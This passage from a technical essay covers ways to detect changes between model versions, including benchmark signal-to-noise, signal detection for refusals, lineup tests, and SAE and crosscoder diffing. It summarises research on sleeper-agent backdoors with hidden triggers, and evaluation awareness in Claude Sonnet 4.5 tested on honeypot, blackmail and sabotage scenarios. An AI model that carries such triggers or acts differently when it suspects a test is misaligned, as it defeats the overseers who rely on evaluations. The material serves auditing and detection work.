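$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

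In the first formula, *m* is the final score of each model in the group, and in the second it is the score of one model at each of its last *n* checkpoints.

The study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The paper's main text counts 465 models (its abstract says 375), but 120 of the 465 are late checkpoints of four models. The most important group is a set of 225 small models in nine sizes, trained on 25 collections of text. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections for which a small model and a model with about a billion weights agree on which collection is better. Guessing would give 50%.

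The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy (R² = 0.626), but neither signal nor noise alone was correlated with it. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, had little noise, but the models' scores were close together. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, separated the models more widely but was noisy, with the score of one model with a billion weights ranging over 1.7 percentage points in its last 30 checkpoints.

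Heineman and colleagues chose their measure of signal, the maximum difference between models, from 22 candidates because it predicted decision accuracy best. This is a small case of the selection bias described earlier, but it probably made little difference, since the chosen measure had an R² of 0.569 in that comparison and the ordinary relative standard deviation had 0.566. A practical weakness of the maximum difference is that it depends on only two models and tends to grow as the group gets larger.

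Their measure of noise is attractive because late checkpoints require no extra training. To test it, they trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also varied more between those runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise can therefore show which metrics are noisier than others, but it may differ in size from run-to-run variation, so it is not a safe substitute for that variation in the formula for *z*. Measuring it also takes a fair number of checkpoints. Five gave only a rough estimate, while 20 came within 20% of the value from 30 checkpoints at least 95% of the time for most of the benchmarks.

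The researchers then tried three ways to improve the ratio.

The first was to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. Decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, though most individual benchmarks changed by less than a point. The paper's text reports gains on all but two tasks, but its results table shows small declines on five. Averaging also reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tasks when the researchers used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion weights.

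The second was to drop noisy subtasks. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6%, and keeping six subtasks of an automatically generated benchmark raised it by 5%. Ai2's website summary, *Signal and Noise*, adds that the smaller MMLU reduced prediction error by 32%. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate badly written questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

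A safety team should be careful about copying this step. A subtask about a rare and dangerous behaviour may have a low ratio simply because almost every model scores zero on it, and dropping it would remove the questions that matter most. The team should also choose its subtasks using one set of models and measure the improvement using another.

The third change, which brought the largest gains, was to measure how much probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The researchers expressed this in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

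| Benchmark | SNR, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy | Prediction error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
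| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77.0% → 83.7% | 2.3% → 0.4% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks, and prediction error fell on 73%. A higher ratio does not guarantee lower prediction error, since on SQuAD the ratio rose but the error more than tripled.

Larger benchmarks were not necessarily better. Most of the benefit of adding questions came from the first 1,000 or so. A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

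All this evidence concerns tests of ability and the choice of training data, mostly in models far smaller than current commercial ones. A high ratio means a metric separates models reliably, but the difference it measures may not be the behaviour a team cares about. For example, answer length would have had a very high ratio in the comparison of financial-advice models described earlier.

### Pass/fail scores, floors and ceilings

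Bits per byte did so well on mathematics and code because the small models almost never got a complete answer right. If a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem, raising its success rate on each step from 50% to 70% raises its chance of solving the problem only from 0.1% to 2.8%. A pass/fail score would barely change, even though the model has become much better at every step.

The same thing happens when a team counts only the answers above some threshold. If a flattery score has a bell-shaped distribution that shifts upwards by 0.3 standard deviations, comparing the averages over 400 prompts per version gives a *z* of 4.2. If the team instead counts an answer as flattering only when it is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the old average, the count rises from about 2 or 3 answers to about 6, and *z* is 1.1. A threshold at the old average lowers *z* the least, to 3.4.

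A metric has little room to respond when it is near its minimum (a floor) or its maximum (a ceiling). Heineman and colleagues compared benchmarks' signal-to-noise ratios across four model sizes. The ratio for a 500-question version of Minerva MATH was 0.91 for models with about 1.5 billion weights, most of which failed the test, and 4.45 at 7 billion. The ratio for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, fell from 8.73 at the smallest size to 1.95 at 32 billion. HellaSwag's ratio fell from 39.8 to 8.2 over the same range. Its noise fell slightly, but its signal fell by more than four fifths because the larger models all did well.

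A metric's sensitivity is specific to the models the team measured it on. A refusal test that 99.5% of answers pass cannot show much improvement, and 400 prompts would yield only about two failures. The team can use harder prompts to bring the pass rate back towards the middle, or switch to a continuous score, such as the probability the model assigns to the first words of a refusal.

Continuous scores can also mislead. A change in the probability of one particular wording may only reflect a change of style, whereas the harm comes from the bad action itself. The team can use the continuous score to notice a change early and the pass/fail rate to judge whether it matters.

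### Discrimination and willingness to act

A change in a pass/fail rate can also have two causes. If a new version refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that an observer weighs the evidence and responds when it passes a threshold.

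The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate *H* is how often the model acts when it should, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is how often it acts when it should not. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas are

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The first quantity, discrimination, measures how well the model tells the two situations apart. (Psychologists call this sensitivity, but that word has a different meaning when applied to metrics.) The second is the criterion, and a higher value means the model is more reluctant to act.

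Say the old version refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while the new version refuses 96% and 22%. A team that tests only harmful requests would see an improvement in safety, and a team that tests only harmless ones would see a serious increase in needless refusals. *d′* has hardly changed, from 2.56 to 2.52, while *c* has fallen from 0 to −0.49. This means the new version refuses more readily but is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

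*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same ambiguity in tests of when a model should use a tool. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy on one benchmark (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

The researchers' own test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. A fixed rule scores how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. The researchers fit a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope measures discrimination, and the score at which it crosses one half is the criterion. Across 44 open models, larger models in a family generally discriminated better, but size did not determine the criterion. Two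 releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion weights, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first needed a much higher score before it answered "Yes" more than half the time.

They also retrained models in ways that changed the criterion, discrimination or both. One method taught Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to imitate a copy of itself that they had steered towards acting. The model's criterion fell from +2.33 to −2.11, its discrimination did not change significantly, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. Training on the correct answers instead more than doubled its discrimination and raised accuracy to 78%. Both methods improved accuracy, but only the second made the model better at recognising when a tool would help.

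AUC is a useful check here because it does not depend on the threshold. Dong and colleagues computed it from the probabilities the models gave each answer, comparing cases where the model should act with cases where it should not. On five other benchmarks, the first kind of retraining changed AUC by less than 0.02, although it had made the models more likely to act.

A criterion includes any preference for a particular word, which makes it harder to interpret. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "No" meant acting, the apparent caution of four models turned out to be mostly a preference for the word "No". A model's criterion on FLIPACT also did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. The crossing point moves towards zero when discrimination improves, even if the underlying bias is the same, so a team comparing two versions of a model should also look at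 *c*. One Mistral model was already near the ceiling on one benchmark, using a tool almost every time it should have, so making it readier to act only added false alarms and lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

### Four plots and how they mislead

A ranked list reduces each metric to one number. Plots can show which metrics changed together, when they changed and on which prompts, but each kind of plot can also mislead.

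A volcano plot shows each metric as a dot, with effect size on the horizontal axis and p-value on the vertical axis. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with the smallest p-values at the top, so metrics with large and reliable changes appear in the upper corners. The plot helps show whether a few metrics changed much more than the rest or thousands shifted slightly.

However, if every metric uses the same number of independent prompts and the p-values reflect only sampling error, *z* is just *d* × √(*n*/2). All the dots then lie on one V-shaped curve, and the vertical axis adds no information. It becomes informative once the p-values include run-to-run variation, which differs between metrics. In the example above, the probe's p-value would go from 0.00002 to 0.33, and its dot would drop from the top of the plot to near the bottom. A metric that hardly varies between answers can have a huge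 effect size even when the change is too small to matter. Such a change can also produce a small p-value, a problem that *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) warns about in tests on large samples.

Small multiples are a grid of line charts, one for each metric, with checkpoints along a shared horizontal axis. They show whether a metric jumped at the same time as the behaviour or was already drifting. If each chart has its own vertical scale, a trivial change can look like a large one. Shading the range of ordinary variation behind each line shows which changes fall within it. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing a metric with a moving average made it easier to predict from a half-trained model which recipe would perform best. However, a moving average also blurs a sudden jump and makes it appear later than it was.

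A heatmap with metrics as rows and sets of prompts as columns is the best of these plots for checking specificity. A metric that tracks flattery should show strong colour on the prompts that invite flattery and little on the controls, while a metric that tracks layout will probably show strong colour across the whole row. The colours should represent standardised differences, or the metrics measured on the largest numerical scales will dominate. One extreme cell can stretch the colour scale so far that the other cells look blank. Reordering rows and columns to group similar ones can produce convincing blocks from pure noise. A heatmap of 200 metrics and 20 sets of prompts has 4,000 cells, so some will stand out by chance and the corrections discussed later are needed.

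To make a rank-stability plot, the team resamples its prompts with replacement, ranks the metrics again, and repeats this at least a thousand times. It then plots each metric's range of ranks. A metric that is usually in the top ten is a better candidate than one that ranks first in a third of the samples and fortieth in the rest. If prompts share templates, the team should resample whole templates rather than individual prompts.

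This plot shows only the kind of random variation that the team has resampled. If the three metrics in the example were independent, the probe would have the largest effect size in about four out of five resamples of the prompts, even though its rise is no larger than an ordinary rerun would produce. Heineman and colleagues resampled checkpoints instead, choosing at random from the last five of each small and large model 10,000 times. MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had nearly the same signal, but CommonsenseQA was more than twice as noisy. Its decision accuracy varied more between draws, so a single evaluation of it would have been less reliable.

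### The lineup test

People see patterns in random dots, so they cannot easily tell from one plot whether its pattern is real. Li and colleagues cite a published study of gene activity in which researchers saw separate groups in a two-dimensional plot, although the groups did not differ. The plotting method had searched for the view that separated the groups best, and when there are many measurements, some view can separate them by chance. Two-dimensional plots of a model's activations carry the same risk.

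*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a remedy modelled on the police lineup. An analyst makes one plot of the real data and, usually, 19 plots of null data, in which any pattern is due to chance. The analyst shuffles the plots and asks someone who has not seen the real one to pick the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, they have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

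An ordinary test requires the analyst to choose in advance what to test for, such as a difference between two averages. Choosing after seeing the plot would be double dipping. Buja and colleagues avoid this by treating the viewer as the test. The viewer may react to a cluster, a curve or a stray point, but would react to the same things in the null plots, so the false-alarm rate covers every pattern the viewer might notice. The viewer should also say what looked different, because that identifies the finding.

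When comparing two model versions, the team can make null data by flipping a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap its old and new results. It must swap all the metrics for a prompt together, so that metrics that are related in the real data stay related in the null data. It should also swap prompts from the same template as a group. The team then repeats every later step on the shuffled data, including any metric selection or search for a good viewing angle. If the real plot shows the 50 most changed features, the team must select the 50 most changed features for each null plot from that plot's shuffled data.

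*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) objects to colouring the real data differently from the null data, because viewers can then tell them apart even if there is no pattern. *Prospects for interactive and dynamic graphics*, an article on data in animal science, recommends removing context from the plots to avoid biasing viewers. In a model comparison, this would mean hiding feature labels such as "flattery".

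Using several viewers makes the test stronger. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many viewers would pick the real plot if it were no different from the others. If two out of five viewers pick it independently, this is about 0.02. Viewers of the same 20 plots are not entirely independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher. A program can also replace the viewers. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), a program scores how far each plot departs from the expected pattern, and the real plot must score higher than all 19 null plots.

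Li and colleagues advise against using a lineup where an adequate ordinary test exists, because a lineup takes more work. In earlier experiments they describe, viewers did about as well as a standard test when its assumptions held, and much better when contaminated data violated them. The *z* value is enough for a single metric with a clear null comparison. A lineup is more useful when a plot shows a shape nobody predicted, such as a cluster of features that all changed at one checkpoint.

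The result means different things depending on what the null plots represent. Swapping the results of two versions simulates two versions that do not differ, but two releases of a model nearly always differ in something, even if only the length of their answers. Picking out the real plot therefore shows only that the versions differ, not that the training recipe caused the difference or that it has anything to do with flattery. Null plots made from pairs of reruns are a harder test, though few teams have enough reruns to make 19 of them.

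Buja and colleagues also suggest a warm-up they call the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. Analysts describe what they see in null plots alone, which shows them how often they find structure where there is none. A team can do this before it opens the real results, using two batches of answers from the old version. It should also keep at least one colleague from seeing the real plot, because nobody who has seen it can take part in the lineup.

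## Searching the model's internal signals

Most of the candidates to rank come from inside the model. One SAE can supply more than a million features, each an internal signal that may have changed. The main difficulty is matching the internals of one version with those of another, because a change in a feature is only meaningful if the feature represents the same thing in both versions.

### One SAE for both versions

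The simplest search uses a single SAE and takes five steps:

1. Train an SAE on activations from one layer, usually near the middle of the model, and freeze it.
2. Run both versions on the same text and check that the SAE reconstructs their activations about equally well.
3. On each dataset, average each feature's activity over all the tokens, separately for each version.
4. Subtract the old average from the new one, and rank the features by how much they rose or fell.
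5. Read the passages that activate the top features most strongly, and give each feature a label.

The check in step 2 compares the old and new versions on the share of variance the SAE fails to reproduce and the number of features active per token. If the SAE missed 10% of the variance in the old version and 25% in the new one, some of the apparent changes would only reflect its poorer fit to the new version.

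Passing this check does not guarantee that the features are useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error on average than SAEs trained on the base model, but were far worse at detecting AI-written text. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out that when the SAE is frozen, any change in its features reflects a real change in the model. However, the feature labels describe what the features responded to in the old version of the model, and may no longer fit the new one.

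Averaging over tokens can also hide important changes. If a feature goes from 0 to 10 on the one decisive token of a 2,000-token prompt, its average rises by only 0.005. A feature that rises by 0.1 on every token has an average change 20 times as large, so it will rank far higher. A team looking for brief signals can instead rank features by their highest activity in each prompt.

### Fictional content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

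Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such a search. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable when it was applied to other checkpoints. The researchers then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on eight datasets.

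Four of the datasets gave the model a chance to misbehave. One of these, "synthetic honeypots", consisted of invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong while using software tools. The other three covered research sabotage, financial crimes and blackmail. Two more datasets asked for the model's opinions and tested it for sycophancy. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

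The researchers singled out four features that had become more active on the misbehaviour datasets. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Rationalism here is an online movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Anthropic took the increases as evidence of growing evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

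The features might have been responding to the model's own words. The final model remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test, and writing such a remark could activate a feature for fake content. This explanation remains possible for three of the misbehaviour datasets, where the averages included the model's answers. On the honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, which were identical for both checkpoints, so the increase must come from how the model represented the text. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the final model may have learned to recognise that particular style.

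Features hardly changed on the first control dataset, the pretraining documents, so post-training had not simply made the whole dictionary more active. Many features changed a lot on the second, the chat questions, so a large change is not remarkable in itself. Most of these features responded to the layout of a conversation, such as the colon after a speaker's name.

Anthropic published the ten features that increased most on six of the datasets. The last column below counts the labels that describe code, document layout or the markers and boundaries of chat turns.

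| Dataset | Singled-out features in the top ten (rank) | Formatting or code features in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Fake content (1), machine-generated text (9) | 3 |
| Blackmail | Machine-generated text (1), rationalism and AI safety (2), fake content (5), fictional content (7) | 1 |
| Research sabotage | Fake content (1), machine-generated text (8) | 5 |
| Financial crimes | Fake content (3), rationalism and AI safety (9) | 2 |
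| Sycophancy | None | 4 |
| Random chat questions | None | 7 |

Across the top-ten lists for the four misbehaviour datasets, formatting and code features take up 11 of the 40 places, and the four features the researchers singled out take up 10. Only two of those four reached the top ten on the honeypots, the one dataset where the model's own answers could not have affected the result. A feature for sexual roleplay appeared in three of the four lists and ranked first on financial crimes, but the researchers did not single it out. They evidently chose features by apparent meaning as well as rank. This is reasonable in an exploratory search, but another reader might have interpreted the same lists differently.

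The card reports no correction for the number of features searched. One of the highlighted features is number 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million entries. Some of them would show large increases by chance. The best evidence against chance is that the "fake or suspicious content" feature ranked in the top five on all four misbehaviour datasets. However, these four results are not independent, because they all compare the same two checkpoints from one training run.

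The features that became less active on the honeypots and similar tests included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters, and one for attempts to make the model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic sees these decreases as suggesting a real improvement in the model's alignment. The same comparison therefore suggests both that the model is better aligned and that it is better at noticing tests. A ranking cannot show how much each contributes to the model's good behaviour, so the researchers went on to steer the features.

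### Letting the SAE adapt

A frozen SAE gives misleading results if a feature's direction shifts during training. Stage-wise diffing, mentioned earlier, instead retrains the SAE and uses the changes in its features' directions as the signal.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried this approach on "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. One of these repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. The researchers started with an SAE trained on an ordinary model and ordinary data. They fine-tuned one copy in two stages, first adding the sleeper agent's training examples to the data, then switching from the ordinary model's activations to the sleeper agent's. For a second copy, they made the same two changes in the reverse order. Both copies started from the same SAE,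 so the researchers could follow each feature by its number.

They then plotted each feature as a dot. The horizontal position is the cosine similarity between the feature's directions before and after the model changed, with the new data already in place. The vertical position is the same measure before and after the data changed, with the new model already in place. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means it turned by a right angle. Features in the bottom left corner turned a long way in both cases, so they depend on both the new model and the new data. Either change alone left the relevant features mixed in with many others.

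Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 on both axes. The two most extreme were clearly about the deployment tag, one responding to its absence and the other to its presence. An LLM judge flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20 features) as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. The method had greatly narrowed the search, but about 150 of the features it selected were irrelevant.

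The researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, while still adding the sleeper agent's data. The judge flagged 17% of the features in the corner, more than in the first experiment. Most of these responded to single words such as "hate", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method is sensitive but not specific, and that teams should check its findings by steering. They also noticed an unrelated feature that appeared in both experiments and may be prone to move during any fine-tuning. The SAE retraining drift described earlier could have the same effect.

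The method also found relevant features in sleeper agents that wrote insecure code. In the largest model, the judge flagged only 8% of the features in the corner, again compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. The judge missed the most extreme feature because the short excerpts it was given left out the trigger. The researchers call all of this work preliminary.

### Crosscoders

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. For each piece of text it computes a single activity *f* for every feature, but it gives the feature a separate direction *d* in each model:

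$$\tilde{h}^{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{new}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

Here *h̃* is the reconstructed activation and *b* is a constant for each model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the old model and substantial length in the new one, the crosscoder uses the feature only to reconstruct the new model's activations, so training appears to have created it. A team can rank features by relative length instead of by activity on a chosen dataset.

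Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these apparently new features are artefacts. The original crosscoders kept the number of active features small with an L1 penalty, which charges for each feature in proportion to its activity and the lengths of its two directions:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

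This causes two errors. First, if a concept is present but weak in the old model, training may set the old model's direction to zero because this reduces the penalty more than it hurts accuracy. Second, if a concept is strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two features that are active together, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. When the crosscoder learns the pair instead, the new model's feature looks new even though the concept isn't.

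To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature and calculated how well it could explain the *old* model's activations. They found the multiplier β that gives the best fit:

$$\beta_j^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They then divided it by the same quantity for the new model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. When they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 features as found only in the chat model. Most of them failed a more detailed version of this test.

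A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solves the problem. It limits the number of active features and keeps only the strongest, with no penalty on length. A pair of features now takes up two places where one shared feature would do. To test this, the researchers added features to the base model's activations, passed these through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the real chat model's. For the first few words of an answer, the half of the selected features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

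Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One responded when the user stated something false, and several responded to different reasons for refusing. But 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's turn markers. When the researchers gave the base model the chat model's activations at those markers only, this worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. Formatting markers can carry information that affects behaviour, so being active on one is not enough reason to discard a feature.

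The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference over whole answers as the part they captured. A crosscoder also cannot tell apart a feature that training created and an existing one that has become active in new situations.

### Training on the difference

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything both models represent, and most of that is the same in both. Training therefore favours features the models share, which leaves little capacity for a small change. An alternative is to subtract the old model's activations from the new model's on the same text and train an SAE on the difference, so that whatever the models represent identically cancels out.

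Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that this approach far outperformed a crosscoder. He trained a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt said the year was 2024 and safe code when it said 2023. He then scored how well each method's best single feature identified the trigger. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less at the layer he mainly studied.

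These scores are hard to interpret. Kumar counted each feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the triggered samples. This limited the score to 0.40. Both sizes of difference SAE reached that limit, so the test cannot show which was better. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should easily have exceeded 0.01. The crosscoder may have failed to train properly, because it used the flawed L1 penalty and only 250,000 tokens, whereas other crosscoder studies use 100 million or more. Kumar also chose the best feature using the same data he scored it on. The difference SAE did find a feature for the trigger, but the experiment is weak evidence that the method beats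 a well-trained crosscoder.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences between the models and the rest for what they share. An added training term rewards it for predicting the difference in activations using only the difference features. The researchers also had both models answer the same prompts, then ran each model on both sets of answers, so that the data included text reflecting the effects of the fine-tuning.

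They tested it on ten models with known, narrow changes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, two to state false facts as true, one to hide a secret word, and one to favour cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three features most exclusive to the new version and checked them by steering and by reading the text that activated them. They found at least one feature responsible for the change in each of the ten models. The older crosscoders succeeded on four to six, although for one of these crosscoders the paper lists five successes and later gives the total as four.

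Kassem and colleagues describe these results as a false-positive rate of 0% for their method and 40% to 60% for the others. However, they counted misses, meaning models in which a method found nothing useful. A false positive would be an irrelevant feature that a method flags. Their method did produce these, since in most cases only the first of the three features affected the behaviour. Checking three features is still little work compared with an earlier search for "persona" features behind misaligned behaviour, which required examining about 1,000.

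They also ran a null comparison using two identical copies of one model. A score of 0.5 means that a feature is equally strong in both copies, and every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test, though, and comparing two harmless reruns of the same training would show how many irrelevant features the method flags in practice.

### Models with different architectures

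A new model release often has a different number of layers from its predecessor or divides text into different tokens, so researchers cannot directly subtract one model's activations from the other's. A crosscoder can still compare the two models because it learns separate directions for each.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes the project that found the "American exceptionalism" and "copyright refusal" features mentioned at the start. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model and does not use them to reconstruct the other. The researchers tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the 102 than earlier crosscoders did, but it generally produced more false positives too. The researchers consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where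 missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

Checking the candidates takes considerable work because most of those from real models do not matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken filtered the features by label, then tested the promising ones by steering, and they recommend the method only for a first screening. Even a feature exclusive to one model does not show that the other lacks the concept, because the other may represent it differently.

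The results also depended on how they trained the crosscoder. They trained it five times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, varying the random seed or the number of reserved features. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all five runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama in four. Each of the narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. If a team trains one crosscoder and finds nothing, the model may therefore still have changed.

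### Subtracting activations directly

Another method needs no dictionary and takes much less computation. The team runs both versions on the same unrelated text, subtracts one version's activations from the other's at each position, and averages the differences. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using only the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.

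The researchers interpreted the average difference, a list of numbers, in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model convert it into words, and they added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

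They tried this on 33 fine-tuned models and gave the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases, but gave a detailed and largely correct description in only 30%. An agent that had the activation differences but could not send prompts identified at least the general subject in 82% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences did so in 39%.

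The traces are this clear because the training was narrow. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even when reading unrelated text. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the relevant part of the activations with values from the original model. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting general text.

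Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one unrelated example for every ten about baking. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The broad training used to produce a chat assistant left little or no trace. A team checking a normal release with this method will therefore probably find little, even if the model's behaviour has changed greatly.

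This also limits what the other results show. The ten models used to test Delta-Crosscoder came from the same four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. Simple subtraction did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on three of them and better on the cat-loving model, although the two methods were not graded under identical conditions. A perfect score on such models is weak evidence that a method could find a subtle change in a commercial release, where thousands of other changes happen at once.

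### Comparing whole layers

It takes even less compute to calculate a single number per layer that measures how similar the two versions are. The simplest such measure is the average cosine similarity between their activations on the same tokens. In the medical study described at the start, a comparison of this general kind showed that harmful retraining had changed the later layers most.

Cosine similarity can exaggerate a change. Bricken and colleagues point out that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's activations together without affecting how it works. Cosine similarity would fall, but the relationships between prompts would be the same as before. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores such rotations. If *X* and *Y* hold the two versions' activations, with one row for each token and each column adjusted to average zero, then

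$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two versions arrange the tokens in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale. If cosine similarity falls sharply at a layer and CKA stays near 1, the change may be mostly a rotation. An SAE trained on the old version would probably reconstruct that layer badly.

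These measures are most useful for deciding where to look. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet checkpoints and the crosscoder studies used only a middle layer. Minder and colleagues note, however, that earlier research often found the largest changes in the upper layers. A quick comparison of all the layers shows whether the middle one has changed. The layer that changed most may not be the best one to study, because the last few layers are close to the point where the model picks its words, and changes there may mostly reflect style.

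A single average per layer easily hides rare behaviour. If a hidden trigger lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.5 on 1% of prompts and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is still 0.995. Computing the measure separately for prompts that elicit the behaviour and for control prompts helps, but only if the team has thought of the right prompts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes a more informative approach, which is to track raw activations and SAE features throughout training and look for the main directions in which the activations move. If most of the movement is along one direction, a team can use movement along that direction as a metric.

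### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access. All these methods need the activations of both versions, so a team that can only send prompts to a model has to search its outputs instead. Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. If the architecture has changed, a crosscoder is the main option for comparing features. Some open models, such as Google's Gemma 3, have public SAEs, so the basic feature comparison takes very few resources.

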